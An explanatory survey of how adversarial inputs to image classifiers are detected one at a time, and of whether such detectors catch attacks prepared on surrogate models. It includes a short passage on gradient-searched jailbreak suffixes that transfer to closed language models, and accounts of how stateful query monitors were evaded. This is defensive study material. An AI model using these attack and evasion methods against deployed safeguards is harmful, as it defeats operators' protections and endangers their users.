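# Detecting adversarial inputs one at a time, and whether this catches attacks transferred from other models

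## Checking inputs one at a time, and attacks prepared on another model

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong or forbidden output. Slightly changing the pixels in a photograph, for example, can make an image classifier mislabel it, and adding a string of odd characters to the end of a prompt can get a language model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Researchers have known since about 2013 that deep neural networks are vulnerable to such inputs, and nobody has found a complete defense.

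Some defences try to train a model to respond correctly to adversarial inputs. Others add a detector to catch manipulated inputs before they do harm. A per-input detector examines a single image or prompt and flags it or lets it pass, without using the sender's earlier submissions. Such a detector is most useful when the attacker prepares the adversarial example on another model, where the defender cannot watch, and then sends it to the target model, perhaps only once.

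### Surrogate and target

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, define an adversarial image as one that is close to an ordinary image but gets a different label from the classifier. The example is targeted if the attacker chose the wrong label in advance. Researchers commonly measure closeness by the number of changed pixels (L0), the Euclidean distance (L2) or the largest change to any one pixel (L∞). Text has no equally natural measure of closeness. A prompt that extracts forbidden instructions counts as adversarial because of the output it produces, regardless of how much it resembles an innocent prompt.

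Finding x′ is easy for someone who has the model's parameters. They compute how the model's error changes with each pixel, nudge the pixels in the direction that increases it, and repeat. Companies that sell access to a model usually keep its parameters private, so an outsider does this on a surrogate model instead and hopes that the result also misleads the target model. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) defines the procedure as x′ = A(S, (x, y)), where the attack algorithm A takes a surrogate S and an image x with true label y, and keeps the distance between x′ and x below a limit ε. Any x′ made this way, without using the target T, is a transferred attack when it is sent to T. The transfer succeeds if T errs, that is, if T(x′) ≠ y.

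Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, ran a simple test of transferred attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes. They trained two networks of different depths, prepared attacks on one (the surrogate) and used them against the other (the target). The simplest method, a single step along the surrogate's gradient that changed no pixel by more than 5% of its range, misled the target on 73.8% of the test pictures. A slower, more careful method succeeded on 59.1%, or 18.8% when it had to produce one particular wrong label. These figures overstate the attacker's likely success, since both networks were trained on the same data.

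An attack that succeeds on the surrogate may still fail on other models. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) studies attacks on models that detect faked faces. It reports that two attacks beat the models they were prepared on 99.78% and 99.96% of the time but transferred poorly to the other models.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes the corresponding method for prompts in its taxonomy of attacks. The attacker downloads an open-weight language model, one whose parameters anybody can inspect, and uses its gradients to search for a suffix that makes the reply begin with a word of agreement such as "Sure". Some suffixes work with any request. Some also work on other models, including closed commercial systems that the attacker can use only through a paid interface.

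### What the attacker knows about the detector

A detector that catches attackers who don't know about it may be useless against those who do, so every detection figure should be reported with what the attacker knew. Carlini and Wagner adapted three levels of attacker knowledge from earlier security research and applied them to ten published detectors. An unaware attacker (their "zero-knowledge adversary") builds adversarial examples against the bare classifier and does not know that a detector is running. A design-aware attacker ("limited-knowledge") knows what type of detector the defender uses and how the defender trained it, but has neither the finished detector nor its exact training data. A fully informed attacker ("perfect-knowledge") has the classifier and the detector, with all their parameters, and searches for an input that defeats both at once.

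The design-aware attacker also relies on transfer. They train their own copy of the defence on separate data of similar size and quality, find inputs that defeat the copy, and send those inputs to the original. Carlini and Wagner run this test only when the detector stops the unaware attacker but not the fully informed one. In other cases the test is unnecessary, because the attacker either succeeds without knowing about the detector or fails even with full knowledge of it.

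These levels rank attackers' knowledge of the detector, which is easy to confuse with access to the target model. Carlini and Wagner's unaware attacker still computes gradients on the real classifier. When the classifier and detector are separate networks, their design-aware attacker also has the real classifier and lacks only the detector. Someone who sends a transferred attack lacks the target model, however much they know about the detector. They may have downloaded a surrogate and never thought about detection, or they may also have trained a stand-in for the detector. If the defender uses a detector that anyone can download, the attacker may even have the detector itself. So testing against unaware attackers who worked on the target model doesn't test against transferred attacks, although many papers offer little else.

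### Defences that remember

An attacker who lacks the target model's parameters can query the model instead of transferring an attack from another one. In a query-based attack, the attacker submits an image, records the output, changes the image slightly and submits it again, until the outputs show which changes will fool the model. This takes hundreds to hundreds of thousands of queries, most of them near-copies of one another. Ordinary customers do not send such series, so a stateful defence stores past queries and searches them for this pattern.

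Chen and colleagues built the first such system aimed at adversarial examples. A neural network converts each picture into a list of 256 numbers, arranged so that pictures that look alike get similar lists. The system measures the average distance from the new list to its 50 nearest neighbours among the same user's stored queries. If the average falls below a threshold, the operator cancels the account. They set the threshold so that 0.1% of the training pictures, streamed in random order, would trigger a detection. One standard attack needed about 325,000 queries and triggered about 6,400 detections for each adversarial example it produced; another needed about 14,700 queries and triggered 288. The best evasion they found passed every query through a network that changed the picture's appearance but kept its label. The attacker still lost 97 accounts per success.

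*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea more strictly and with less computation. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, slides a short window along the image, computes a secret hash (a scrambled code that nobody can reverse) at each position, and keeps 50 of the hashes as a fingerprint. It treats two pictures that share more than 25 hashes as near-copies, even if they came from different accounts. In trials with five attacks on four image datasets, Blacklight detected every attack before it finished, usually within two to six queries, and flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary pictures.

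In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) later defeated Blacklight and similar stateful defences almost completely. Their attack used the defence's own rejections to learn how different successive queries had to be to avoid rejection. Ali, Azad and colleagues, in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, found weaknesses in newer designs that had resisted this attack.

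Detectors that look for a series of related queries can miss transferred attacks, because there may be no series to find. Chen and colleagues state that their approach "by definition can not detect zero-query attacks", meaning attacks worked out entirely offline. Their detector needs 50 stored queries to compare before it can raise an alarm, and a transferred attack may be the first query a new user sends. Blacklight needs at least one earlier near-copy, and Li and colleagues also concede that it does not protect against transferred attacks.

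Stateful defences can detect some transferred attacks, though Ali and colleagues say nobody has yet systematically measured how well they do so. An attacker who trains the surrogate by querying the target can be detected through those queries. When Chen and colleagues tried this, the attack took 8,192 queries, set off 82 detections and worked 14% of the time. An attacker who sends several versions of one picture to improve the odds also creates a short series, and Blacklight could match the second version to the first. But an attacker who downloads a surrogate and sends one picture creates no series to detect. Sitawarin and colleagues assume this kind of attacker, who can use any public model for the task but cannot train one or run a long series of queries. They argue that operators can hinder query-based attacks by limiting and monitoring queries, which leaves transfer as the remaining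 threat.

Chen and colleagues addressed this gap by adding a different kind of defence, ensemble adversarial training. The defender makes adversarial examples on several fixed models of varied architecture and trains the target to label them correctly. This training reduced the success rate of the single-step attack from a surrogate not used in the training from 73.8% to 14.4%. The slower attack's success rate fell from 59.1% to 16.4%, and that of its targeted version from 18.8% to 1.0%. The query monitor worked as well as before, but the newly trained model mislabelled 14.6% of unaltered pictures, against 7.8% for the original. Li and colleagues paired Blacklight with the same kind of training and report no successes for the one surrogate-based attack they ran, again on CIFAR-10.

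Later training methods reduce accuracy less. PubDef, developed by Sitawarin and colleagues, trains the target model against attacks prepared on a few well-chosen public models. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by only about two percentage points. Under the worst transferred attack they tried, the model labelled about 62% of pictures correctly, compared with 36% for the best earlier model.

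Hardening also doesn't alert the operator to an attempted attack, whether or not the model answers correctly. Per-input detection is useful in practice because an operator needs a flag to know when to block the sender, hold back a decision or call in a human. When the attack is the first query, only a test of the input itself can provide that flag. Chen and colleagues were not hopeful about this approach, and turned to query histories partly because judging single inputs had "proven difficult".

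### Three meanings of "transfer"

Anyone who searches the literature for evidence on this question soon meets the word "transfer" attached to quite different experiments.

In the sense used so far, a transferred attack is prepared on a surrogate model and then used on the target. *Where Classification Fails, Interpretation Rises* (2017) contains an early test of such attacks. Its detector flags an image when the label for the whole image differs from the label a second classifier gives to a mask derived from that image. It caught most adversarial examples, both when the attacker had prepared them on the classifier itself and in what the paper calls a "transferred setting". But it also flagged more than 30% of ordinary images in most of the tests.

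In other work, "transfer" means using a detector built for one model on another, and doesn't involve an attacker's surrogate model. This matters to a company that runs many models and would like to maintain one detector. For language models, whether a detector transfers depends on its input. A detector that classifies the text of the prompt can be used with any model, but one that uses internal activations is tied more closely to the model it was built for. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports that the layers most indicative of safety differ between models, and even between prompts to the same model, so a detector fixed to one layer may fail on a new model.

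A third group of papers changes only the attack algorithm between training and testing the detector. Under the heading "Transferability", *Exploiting the Inherent Limitation of L0 Adversarial Examples* (2018) trains a detector on one attack that alters a few pixels and tests it on another. On CIFAR-10, the detector flagged 99.4% of examples from the second attack, and 98.7% when the two attacks were swapped. *Adversarial Detector with Robust Classifier* (2022) similarly tests how well its detector "can be transferred to unseen attacks". These results are useful for judging whether a detector can be reused against a new attack algorithm, but they don't measure how many attacks transferred from another model it would catch.

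These questions arise together in practice. Defenders often train a detector on standard attacks against their own model. A transferred attack is prepared on a different model, quite possibly with an algorithm designed to improve transfer, which the detector wasn't trained on either. A test that changes just the source model or just the algorithm covers only part of the problem.

### Measuring a detector

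The detection rate is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of ordinary inputs that it flags wrongly. Most detectors compute a suspicion score and compare it with a threshold, so an operator who lowers the threshold to catch more attacks also flags more ordinary inputs. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, proved a trade-off of this kind for stateful defences and found it in practice at every threshold they tried. A detection rate is therefore of little use without its false positive rate, since a detector that flags every input has a detection rate of 100%.

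Many transferred attacks fail, so a detector's success rate on all attempts can differ from its rate on the attacks that mislead the target. Suppose an attacker sends 1,000 altered pictures, of which 200 mislead the target, and a detector flags 850 of the 1,000. If those 850 consist of 790 harmless failures and 60 successes, the detector has caught 85% of all attempts but only 30% of the successful ones. The rate for all attempts can also understate a detector's value. For example, a detector that reads the target's internal state may miss failed attacks that barely changed that state, which lowers its overall rate even though those attacks were harmless.

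Some detection papers do separate successful attacks from failed ones. *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (2023) gives a separate detection rate for adversarial examples that fool the network and started from correctly classified images; for its own detector the rate is close to 100%. *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* (2020) uses the "undetected rate", the share of all adversarial examples that both fool the classifier and escape the detector. This is close to what an operator cares about, but it combines how often attacks succeed with how often the detector catches them. If a fraction s of attacks succeed and the detector flags a fraction d of those, the undetected rate is s × (1 − d). Attacks that transfer 10% of the time give an undetected rate of 10% with no detector. Attacks that transfer 74% of the time give 7.4% with a detector that catches nine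 in ten of the successful ones. Because such different situations can give similar rates, a paper on transferred attacks ought to report s and d separately. The detection rate over all attempts is still useful to an operator who wants to identify attackers, since flagging a failed attempt identifies its sender just as well.

Many papers summarise a detector with a single number, the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold loosens. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUC applies to any yes-or-no classifier. For example, the deepfake detectors mentioned earlier had an average AUC of 93.1% on the type of forgery they had trained on and 62.6% on a different dataset.

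The AUC is convenient for comparing methods, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether to deploy one because it averages over all false positive rates, including ones no operator would tolerate. For example, if a detector scores 5% of ordinary inputs above every attack and the other 95% below every attack, its AUC is 0.95, but it catches no attacks at a false positive rate of 1%.

The rarer attacks are, the lower the false positive rate has to be. Suppose a service receives a million inputs a day, of which 100 are attacks, and its detector has a 95% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate. The detector would flag 95 of the attacks and 9,999 of the 999,900 ordinary inputs. Of these 10,094 flags, 0.94% would be correct, so a reviewer would open about 106 flagged inputs for each real attack.

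Catching more attacks hardly helps here, because even catching all 100 would raise the share of correct flags only to 1%. Lowering the false alarm rate helps much more. At the 0.1% rate that Chen and colleagues chose, about 9% of the flags would be correct. They warn that practical use may require an even lower rate, and note that some detection research uses a rate of about 5%, which in this example means 50,000 false alarms a day. For half of the flags to be correct, the detector could raise only about one false alarm per 10,500 ordinary inputs.

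How much harm a false alarm does depends on how the operator responds. Li and colleagues reject the suspicious query but leave the account open, partly because an honest user then loses little. On a photo-tagging site, wrongly refusing one query in a hundred might be only a nuisance. At the same rate, an operator who closes accounts at the first flag would shut out thousands of honest users a day.

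## What detectors measure in an image

A detector may compute its suspicion score from the image alone or from the target model's response to it. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) call these approaches input-based and model-based detection in *FeatureLens*.

An input-based detector computes its score s(x′) from the altered image x′ alone, without using the target model T. An attack prepared on a surrogate model therefore gets a different score from one prepared on T only if its perturbation (the pattern of pixel changes) looks different. For a given image, the score is the same whether or not the attack fools T.

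A model-based score, s(x′, T), depends on how much the image disturbs T's computation. An attack computed on T is designed to disturb it. An attack transferred from another model may barely disturb T if it fails. If it succeeds, it must have disturbed T enough to change the label, though it may have done so by a smaller margin or disturbed a different part of the network than an attack computed on T would.

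If attacks from different models look alike, an input-based detector should catch transferred attacks about as often as direct ones made with the same algorithm. It should also catch transferred attacks that fail to fool the target model about as often as those that succeed. A model-based detector should catch fewer transferred attacks overall, and many of those it misses should be failed attacks. How well it catches successful transfers is harder to predict and depends on the score it uses.

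### Distance from normal data

A neural network processes a picture in layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called its activations or features, and the last layer gives a probability for every class. Several detectors compare a picture's features with those of normal pictures.

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, start from the idea that natural pictures occupy only a thin, curved sheet (a manifold) within the space of all possible pixel combinations. An adversarial perturbation changes the model's label without changing what the picture shows, so they reason that it must push the picture off the sheet. They look for this in the last hidden layer, just before the output, where the sheets for different classes should have a simpler shape. If φ(x) stands for the features of picture x in that layer,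 its kernel density score is

K(x) = Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²),

where the sum runs over the training pictures xᵢ of the class that the model assigned to x. A training picture very close to x adds nearly 1 to the sum, and a distant one adds nearly 0. The bandwidth σ determines what counts as close. If it is too small, the estimate has gaps between the training pictures; if it is too large, it blurs the shape of the data. The detector flags x when −log K(x) exceeds a threshold, meaning that x has few close neighbours in its assigned class.

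Feinman and colleagues tracked this density during an attack on images of handwritten digits. The density for the true class fell while the density for the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed near the point where the label changed.

The score works less well when an adversarial image is very close to normal images of the wrong class. For such cases, the detector also measures the model's uncertainty. It runs the network 50 times, randomly switching off some units each time (a technique called dropout), and computes how much the outputs vary. High variance suggests high uncertainty, which is common near the boundary between two classes.

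Variance and density change differently depending on how much the attacker alters the image. Feinman and colleagues ran two versions of an iterative attack on CIFAR-10. When the attack stopped as soon as the predicted label changed, 83.4% of the altered images had higher variance than their originals and 76.4% had lower density. When it continued well beyond that point, 4.0% had higher variance and 98.8% had lower density.

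Attackers who rely on transfer have a reason to push an image far past the surrogate's boundary, since high-confidence attacks often transfer better, as Meng notes in *MagNet* (2017). But the same image may be only just across the target's boundary. A detector might then catch it by its variance, but would have to use density to catch an image deep inside the target's wrong class.

Density measures can also miss differences in how a point's neighbours are arranged. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a normal and an adversarial point that have the same number of neighbours within a fixed distance, the same average distance to their nearest neighbours and the same kernel density. Their local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), however, is about 1.53 for the normal point and 4.36 for the adversarial one.

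LID measures how quickly neighbours accumulate with distance. In m dimensions, doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 2ᵐ, so the rate of growth reveals the dimension. Ma and colleagues estimate it from the distances r₁ to rₖ between x and its k nearest neighbours, in increasing order:

LID(x) = −[(1/k) Σ ln(rᵢ / rₖ)]⁻¹.

For example, neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give an estimate of 1.7. Neighbours at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4.0 give 12.5, because all four appear only as the radius approaches 4, which is typical of high-dimensional spaces.

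Adversarial pictures should score higher because an attacker can change every pixel, including in combinations that don't occur in natural pictures. The altered picture moves off its sheet but stays close to it. Ma and colleagues expect its neighbours to come from more than one sheet, and so to span more dimensions than neighbours from a single sheet would.

The detector computes local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) at every layer, comparing the picture with its 20 or 30 nearest neighbors in a random batch of 100 normal pictures. A logistic regression combines these estimates into a probability of attack, and the operator applies a threshold to it. Training requires examples of attacks, and it also uses pictures with random noise of similar size. These noisy pictures are labeled normal, so the detector cannot succeed just by flagging every disturbed picture.

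Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure distance to class averages instead of individual neighbours. They compute the mean features μ_c of each class c and one covariance matrix C for all classes, which describes how widely the features spread and how they vary together. With f(x) for the features of x, the confidence score is

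M(x) = max over c of −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ C⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

This is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. The distance measures each deviation relative to the normal spread. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10. A deviation of 5 adds 25 to the squared distance in the first feature but only 0.25 in the second. Squared Euclidean distance would add 25 in both cases.

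Lee and colleagues first change the picture slightly in the direction that raises M, which helped separate normal from abnormal pictures in their experiments. They then compute M at every layer and add the results, using weights from a logistic regression. A low total indicates an abnormal picture. For one of their main measures, they set the threshold so that 95% of normal pictures pass, a false positive rate of 5%.

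Kernel density, LID and Mahalanobis distance are all computed from the target model's internal features, so they measure how the model responds to an image. If a transferred attack fails, the features in the last hidden layer probably remain near those of the correct class. A detector that uses that layer then lets the image through, which is harmless because the model still classifies it correctly. If the attack succeeds, the features have moved away from those of the correct class, but they may not end up where a direct attack would have moved them.

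The choice of layer should matter too. On CIFAR-10, Ma and colleagues could distinguish attacks by their LID only in the last few layers, and most clearly at the output. Lee and colleagues found that scores from early layers often worked better than those from the final features, including for one of the attacks. Early layers respond to simple local patterns in the pixels, so their features should depend less on whether the attack changes the label. The Mahalanobis detector's performance should therefore drop less than the LID detector's when the attack was made on a surrogate model.

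Both detectors, however, use example attacks to learn how much weight to give each layer, and the defender usually prepares these examples on the target model itself. Lee and colleagues point out that layers that do not help with detection get weights close to zero. If transferred attacks show up mainly in one of those layers, the combined score will hardly change.

An early test supports some of these doubts. In *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) report that LID was ineffective against attacks generated on another network. How serious this is depends on how many of the missed attacks misled the target network.

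### Change under processing

Other detectors alter the image and measure how much the image or the model's answer changes. Feature squeezing, which Xu, Evans and Qi introduced in *Feature Squeezing* (2017), removes detail that the model does not need to recognise the object. They argue that this surplus detail gives attackers much of their opportunity to construct adversarial inputs.

One of the three kinds of squeezer reduces the number of possible colour values. With pixel values between 0 and 1, it multiplies each value by 2ⁱ − 1, rounds to the nearest whole number and divides by 2ⁱ − 1, where i is the number of bits to keep. At four bits, 0.52 and 0.54 both become 0.533, so a perturbation that changed one into the other disappears. But 0.49 becomes 0.467 and 0.51 becomes 0.533, so rounding can also enlarge a small change.

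A second squeezer replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it, which removes isolated bright or dark pixels. It works well against attacks that change a few pixels by a lot, which colour reduction often cannot undo. The remaining squeezer averages each patch of the image with similar patches from a larger area around it.

The detector runs the target model on the original picture and on the squeezed one, then adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities. This sum, the L1 distance, ranges from 0 to 2. Suppose a model with three classes gives an adversarial picture the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) before squeezing and (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) afterwards. The score is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0 = 1.0. A clean picture with (0.90, 0.06, 0.04) before and (0.85, 0.10, 0.05) afterwards scores 0.05 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.10, so a threshold of 0.5 separates the two.

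Xu and colleagues use several squeezers and keep the highest score, because an operator does not know which attack to expect. They set the threshold using only legitimate pictures, so that no more than 5% of them score above it. With the best combination of squeezers for each dataset, the threshold was 0.0029 for handwritten digits, 1.1402 for CIFAR-10 and 1.2128 for ImageNet. The adversarial picture in the example scored 1.0, so it would go undetected at the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet thresholds.

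The thresholds differ because squeezing affects some pictures much more than others. Reducing the digits to pure black and white lowered the model's accuracy on legitimate pictures only from 99.43% to 99.33%, while median smoothing on CIFAR-10 lowered it from 94.84% to 89.29%. Many harmless pictures therefore get high scores, and taking the highest of several scores makes this worse. Since each set of probabilities adds up to 1, the L1 score is twice the probability that moves between classes. On CIFAR-10, squeezing must move more than 57% of the probability before the detector raises an alarm, so an attack that gives the wrong label only a narrow lead can easily escape.

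The signal again comes from the target's response. The target will usually label a failed transfer correctly both before and after squeezing, so the score will be low. A successful transfer gets a high score only if squeezing undoes much of its effect. It may not, because a perturbation that misleads two different networks probably depends less on the fine details of either, and so may still work after rounding and smoothing.

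Some of Xu and colleagues' results support this, although they prepared their attacks on the target itself. Median smoothing raised the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy from 0% to 84% on images from a slow, carefully optimised attack, but only from 15% to 38% on images from the single-step attack. The single-step perturbations were somewhat larger, which may explain part of the gap. But the single-step attack also transferred better in Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, so feature squeezing should catch a smaller share of successful transfers than of successful direct attacks.

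MagNet uses a trained network to process the picture. An autoencoder compresses its input into a simpler representation and then tries to reconstruct it. Meng trains one on normal pictures only, so it should reproduce those well and other pictures less well. If ae(x) is the reconstruction, the score is the reconstruction error

E(x) = ‖x − ae(x)‖ₚ.

MagNet can measure the error with both p = 1, which adds up the changes to all pixels, and p = 2, which gives more weight to large changes. The operator chooses an acceptable false positive rate and sets the threshold as low as that rate allows on a separate set of normal images, so no attack examples are needed.

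This score does not involve the target model, so it should be the same whether the attack works or fails, and the surrogate should affect it only through the size and pattern of the perturbation. Attackers who want a picture to work on an unfamiliar model often accept larger perturbations, so transferred attacks might be easier to catch than direct ones. Small perturbations are harder to catch, because the perturbed picture's reconstruction error may be no larger than that of a normal picture.

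For those cases MagNet has another detector, which compares the target's output for the picture, P, with its output for the reconstruction, Q. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ R) + ½ KL(Q ‖ R), with R = (P + Q)/2,

where KL(P ‖ R) = Σ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ/Rᵢ) measures how far P departs from R. The divergence is zero when the outputs agree and grows as they move apart.

When a model is very confident, reconstructing the image can change the raw scores substantially but barely change the probabilities. If the raw scores for two classes are 10 and 0, the model gives the leading class a probability of 0.99995. If the reconstruction lowers the 10 to 6, the probability is still 0.998. MagNet therefore divides the raw scores by a constant greater than 1, called the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. With a temperature of 10, the same reconstruction lowers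 the probability from 0.73 to 0.65, which is easy to detect.

MagNet rejects an image if any of its detectors flags it. Before classifying the remaining images, it passes them through an autoencoder, which may remove small perturbations that the detectors missed.

MagNet combines both types of signal, so it is a good test of the predictions. Among transferred attacks of similar size, reconstruction error should flag successful and failed attacks at about the same rate, while the divergence detector should flag mainly the successful ones. Success would have to mean misleading the classifier when the final clean-up step is left out.

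### A second network trained to recognise attacks

A defender can also train a network to distinguish normal pictures from adversarial ones. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) attach a small detector network to one of the classifier's layers. The detector receives that layer's activations and outputs a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability that the picture is adversarial.

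The classifier is first trained as usual, and its parameters are then frozen. An attack on the classifier produces an adversarial copy of every training picture. The detector trains on the originals, labelled 0, and the copies, labelled 1. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, attaching the detector to a middle layer of the classifier worked best for most attacks. Half of the detector's training pictures are adversarial, so 0.5 is a natural threshold, but it is too low where attacks are rare.

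The detector can learn to recognise perturbations only if they have something in common. Metzen and colleagues suggest that attacks move images away from normal data towards a nearby class boundary, and that the detector learns to recognise those directions. If so, it may also catch attacks that transfer successfully from other models. An attack made on a surrogate whose boundaries are similar to the target's should move the image in a direction that misleads the target and that the detector recognises. The detector may miss an attack from a surrogate with different boundaries, but that attack is also more likely to fail.

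A difference between the attack algorithm used in training and the one used later may cause more trouble. In the CIFAR-10 tests, detectors trained on an iterative attack also recognised the simpler single-step attack, but the reverse did not hold. Detectors trained on large perturbations were poor at recognising smaller ones. A detector trained on standard attacks may therefore miss one designed for transfer, even if the surrogate closely resembles the target.

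A trained detector does not have to read the target's activations. In *Adversarial Detection without Model Information*, Moitra, Kim and Panda (2022) train a small stand-alone network that uses neither the classifier's parameters nor its outputs. Its score, which they call energy, is the average absolute value of the activations in a layer:

E = (1/n) Σ |zᵢ|,

where z₁ to zₙ are the layer's activations. Training pushes the energy of normal pictures towards one chosen value and that of adversarial pictures towards another. It proceeds one layer at a time, with the earlier layers frozen, so each new layer can widen the gap. The threshold is a chosen percentile of the energies of 200 normal pictures, and the detector flags any picture above it.

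The gap widens because the network amplifies small differences between inputs. Moitra and colleagues found that it amplified them much more than the first layers of an ordinary classifier did. Designers of robust classifiers, by contrast, usually want small changes in the input to have little effect on the output.

Since the signal is in the image, the detector should work whichever model the attacker used, provided the perturbations look similar. Consistent with this, Moitra and colleagues report that after they trained it on attacks from a model other than the target, it could recognise attacks prepared on a third model. It may still miss perturbations with a different pattern, because it depends on examples of attacks.

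### Recent designs

*NeuroTrace* and *FeatureLens* take these approaches in opposite directions: NeuroTrace records activity throughout the target model, while FeatureLens does without the model entirely.

*NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida and Khan, 2026) turns the model's processing of each image into a graph. Each node represents a single unit or, in convolutional layers, the output of one filter. It stores the average activation, the activation's overall size and the proportion of inactive values. The method removes nodes whose activation falls below a threshold τ. Edges connect nodes in successive layers when one contributes to the other, and carry values derived from the model's weights.

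A graph neural network, which combines information from neighbouring nodes, then classifies the whole graph. It trains on graphs from normal and adversarial pictures and outputs a probability of attack, which the operator can compare with a threshold. The model's weights are the same for every picture, so only the activations and the parts of the graph that remain active can indicate an attack.

NeuroTrace measures the target model's response across many layers. It might detect a transferred attack that disturbed the early layers but failed to change the label, which a detector that uses only the last layer would miss. Like Metzen and colleagues' detector, it depends on the attacks in its training set.

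The published tests are not very demanding in one respect, because they let an attack change each pixel by up to 30% of its range. The single-step attack that Xu and colleagues ran on CIFAR-10 changed pixels by at most 1.6%. Ben Hmida and Khan also did not test attackers who try to evade the detector. The method is slow. For a small CIFAR-10 model, they measured 16 to 21 seconds to extract each graph, which had about 2,300 nodes and 109,000 edges, although they elsewhere estimate 15 to 25 milliseconds when processing images in batches. They consider the current version best suited to audits and investigations after the fact.

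FeatureLens reduces an image to 51 numbers without using the target model. Nine describe spatial frequencies, which show how much of the image consists of broad, gradual changes and how much of fine detail. Another 39 describe gradients, meaning how sharply brightness changes between neighbouring pixels and in which directions. Two summarise edges and texture, and the last measures how far the image departs from a reference set of normal images.

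Yang and colleagues put all 51 numbers on a common scale and pass them to a small conventional classifier, which classifies the picture as adversarial or not. They expect attacks to leave traces mainly in fine detail and in the pattern of gradients, and in their analysis, frequency and gradient features did contribute most to the classifier's output.

The FeatureLens paper also proves that a linear rule can separate a clean picture from its adversarial version. But the proof constructs the rule from those two pictures, and a rule built this way can separate any two distinct points. A useful detector needs a single rule that works for pictures it has not seen, so the evidence for FeatureLens comes from experiments.

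FeatureLens should give the same score to a given picture whether or not it misleads the target. Among transferred attacks, it should be weakest against those whose perturbations have unfamiliar frequencies or gradients, such as smoother ones than those in its training set. It could also wrongly flag harmless pictures, because sharpening, compression and camera noise change the same features. Feinman et al. and Ma et al. trained their detectors to treat noisy pictures as ordinary, but Yang et al. trained FeatureLens only on normal and adversarial pictures, so it may raise more false alarms on the processed photographs that people commonly upload.

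## How well attacks transfer, and whether transferred images look different

An attack computed on one image classifier may fool another almost every time or almost never. Much depends on how similar the two models are and how far the attacker is allowed to change the image.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, compared 23 attack methods on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. They prepared the attacks on ResNet-50, a common image classifier, and changed each pixel value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. Their baseline method, which repeatedly steps along ResNet-50's gradient, misled three other convolutional networks (models that, like ResNet-50, scan a picture with small filters) on 79.6%, 72.7% and 43.6% of the pictures. It misled ViT, a transformer that cuts the picture into patches and relates them to one another, on 21.2%. ViT mislabels 5.3%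 of the pictures even without an attack.

One of the strongest methods trains a separate network to generate perturbations. It misled each of the three convolutional targets more than 99% of the time and ViT 72.5% of the time. Halving the allowed pixel change cut its success rate to 49.2% on the hardest convolutional target and 22.9% on ViT.

### Any wrong answer, or a particular one

A plain iterative attack tends to exploit quirks of the surrogate that other models lack. One remedy is momentum, which averages out the quirks by letting earlier gradients influence each step:

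gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + ∇L(xₜ) / ‖∇L(xₜ)‖₁, xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁).

Here ∇L(xₜ) is the gradient of the surrogate's error at step t, μ sets how much gradients from earlier steps count, and α is the step size. Other methods compute the gradient on altered copies of the image, such as resized copies or copies cut into blocks that the attacker shuffles and rotates. A perturbation that works on all the copies is less likely to depend on details of one model.

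Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, tested more than a hundred methods on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with the same limit of 16. The table shows the percentage of pictures on which each of some of these methods succeeded, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Swin is another transformer.

| Method | Wrong label sought | ResNet-50 itself | VGG-16 | ViT | Swin | Adversarially trained model |
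|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain iterative | any | 99.6 | 36.5 | 7.5 | 15.7 | 39.7 |
| Momentum | any | 99.9 | 57.9 | 14.5 | 28.1 | 40.6 |
| Shuffled blocks | any | 99.0 | 96.8 | 54.3 | 84.7 | 44.8 |
| Shuffled blocks | a particular one | 100.0 | 27.2 | 4.4 | 29.2 | 0.0 |
| Learned transformations | any | 99.5 | 95.1 | 63.2 | 86.4 | 48.6 |
| Learned transformations | a particular one | 100.0 | 80.5 | 41.5 | 84.3 | 0.2 |

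Shuffling blocks loses most of its success when the attacker wants one particular wrong label. The method that learns which transformations to combine loses far less, and makes Swin give the chosen label 84.3% of the time. For undefended models, it is therefore no longer safe to rely on Zhao and colleagues' earlier statement that most transferred attacks could not achieve substantial success at producing a chosen label.

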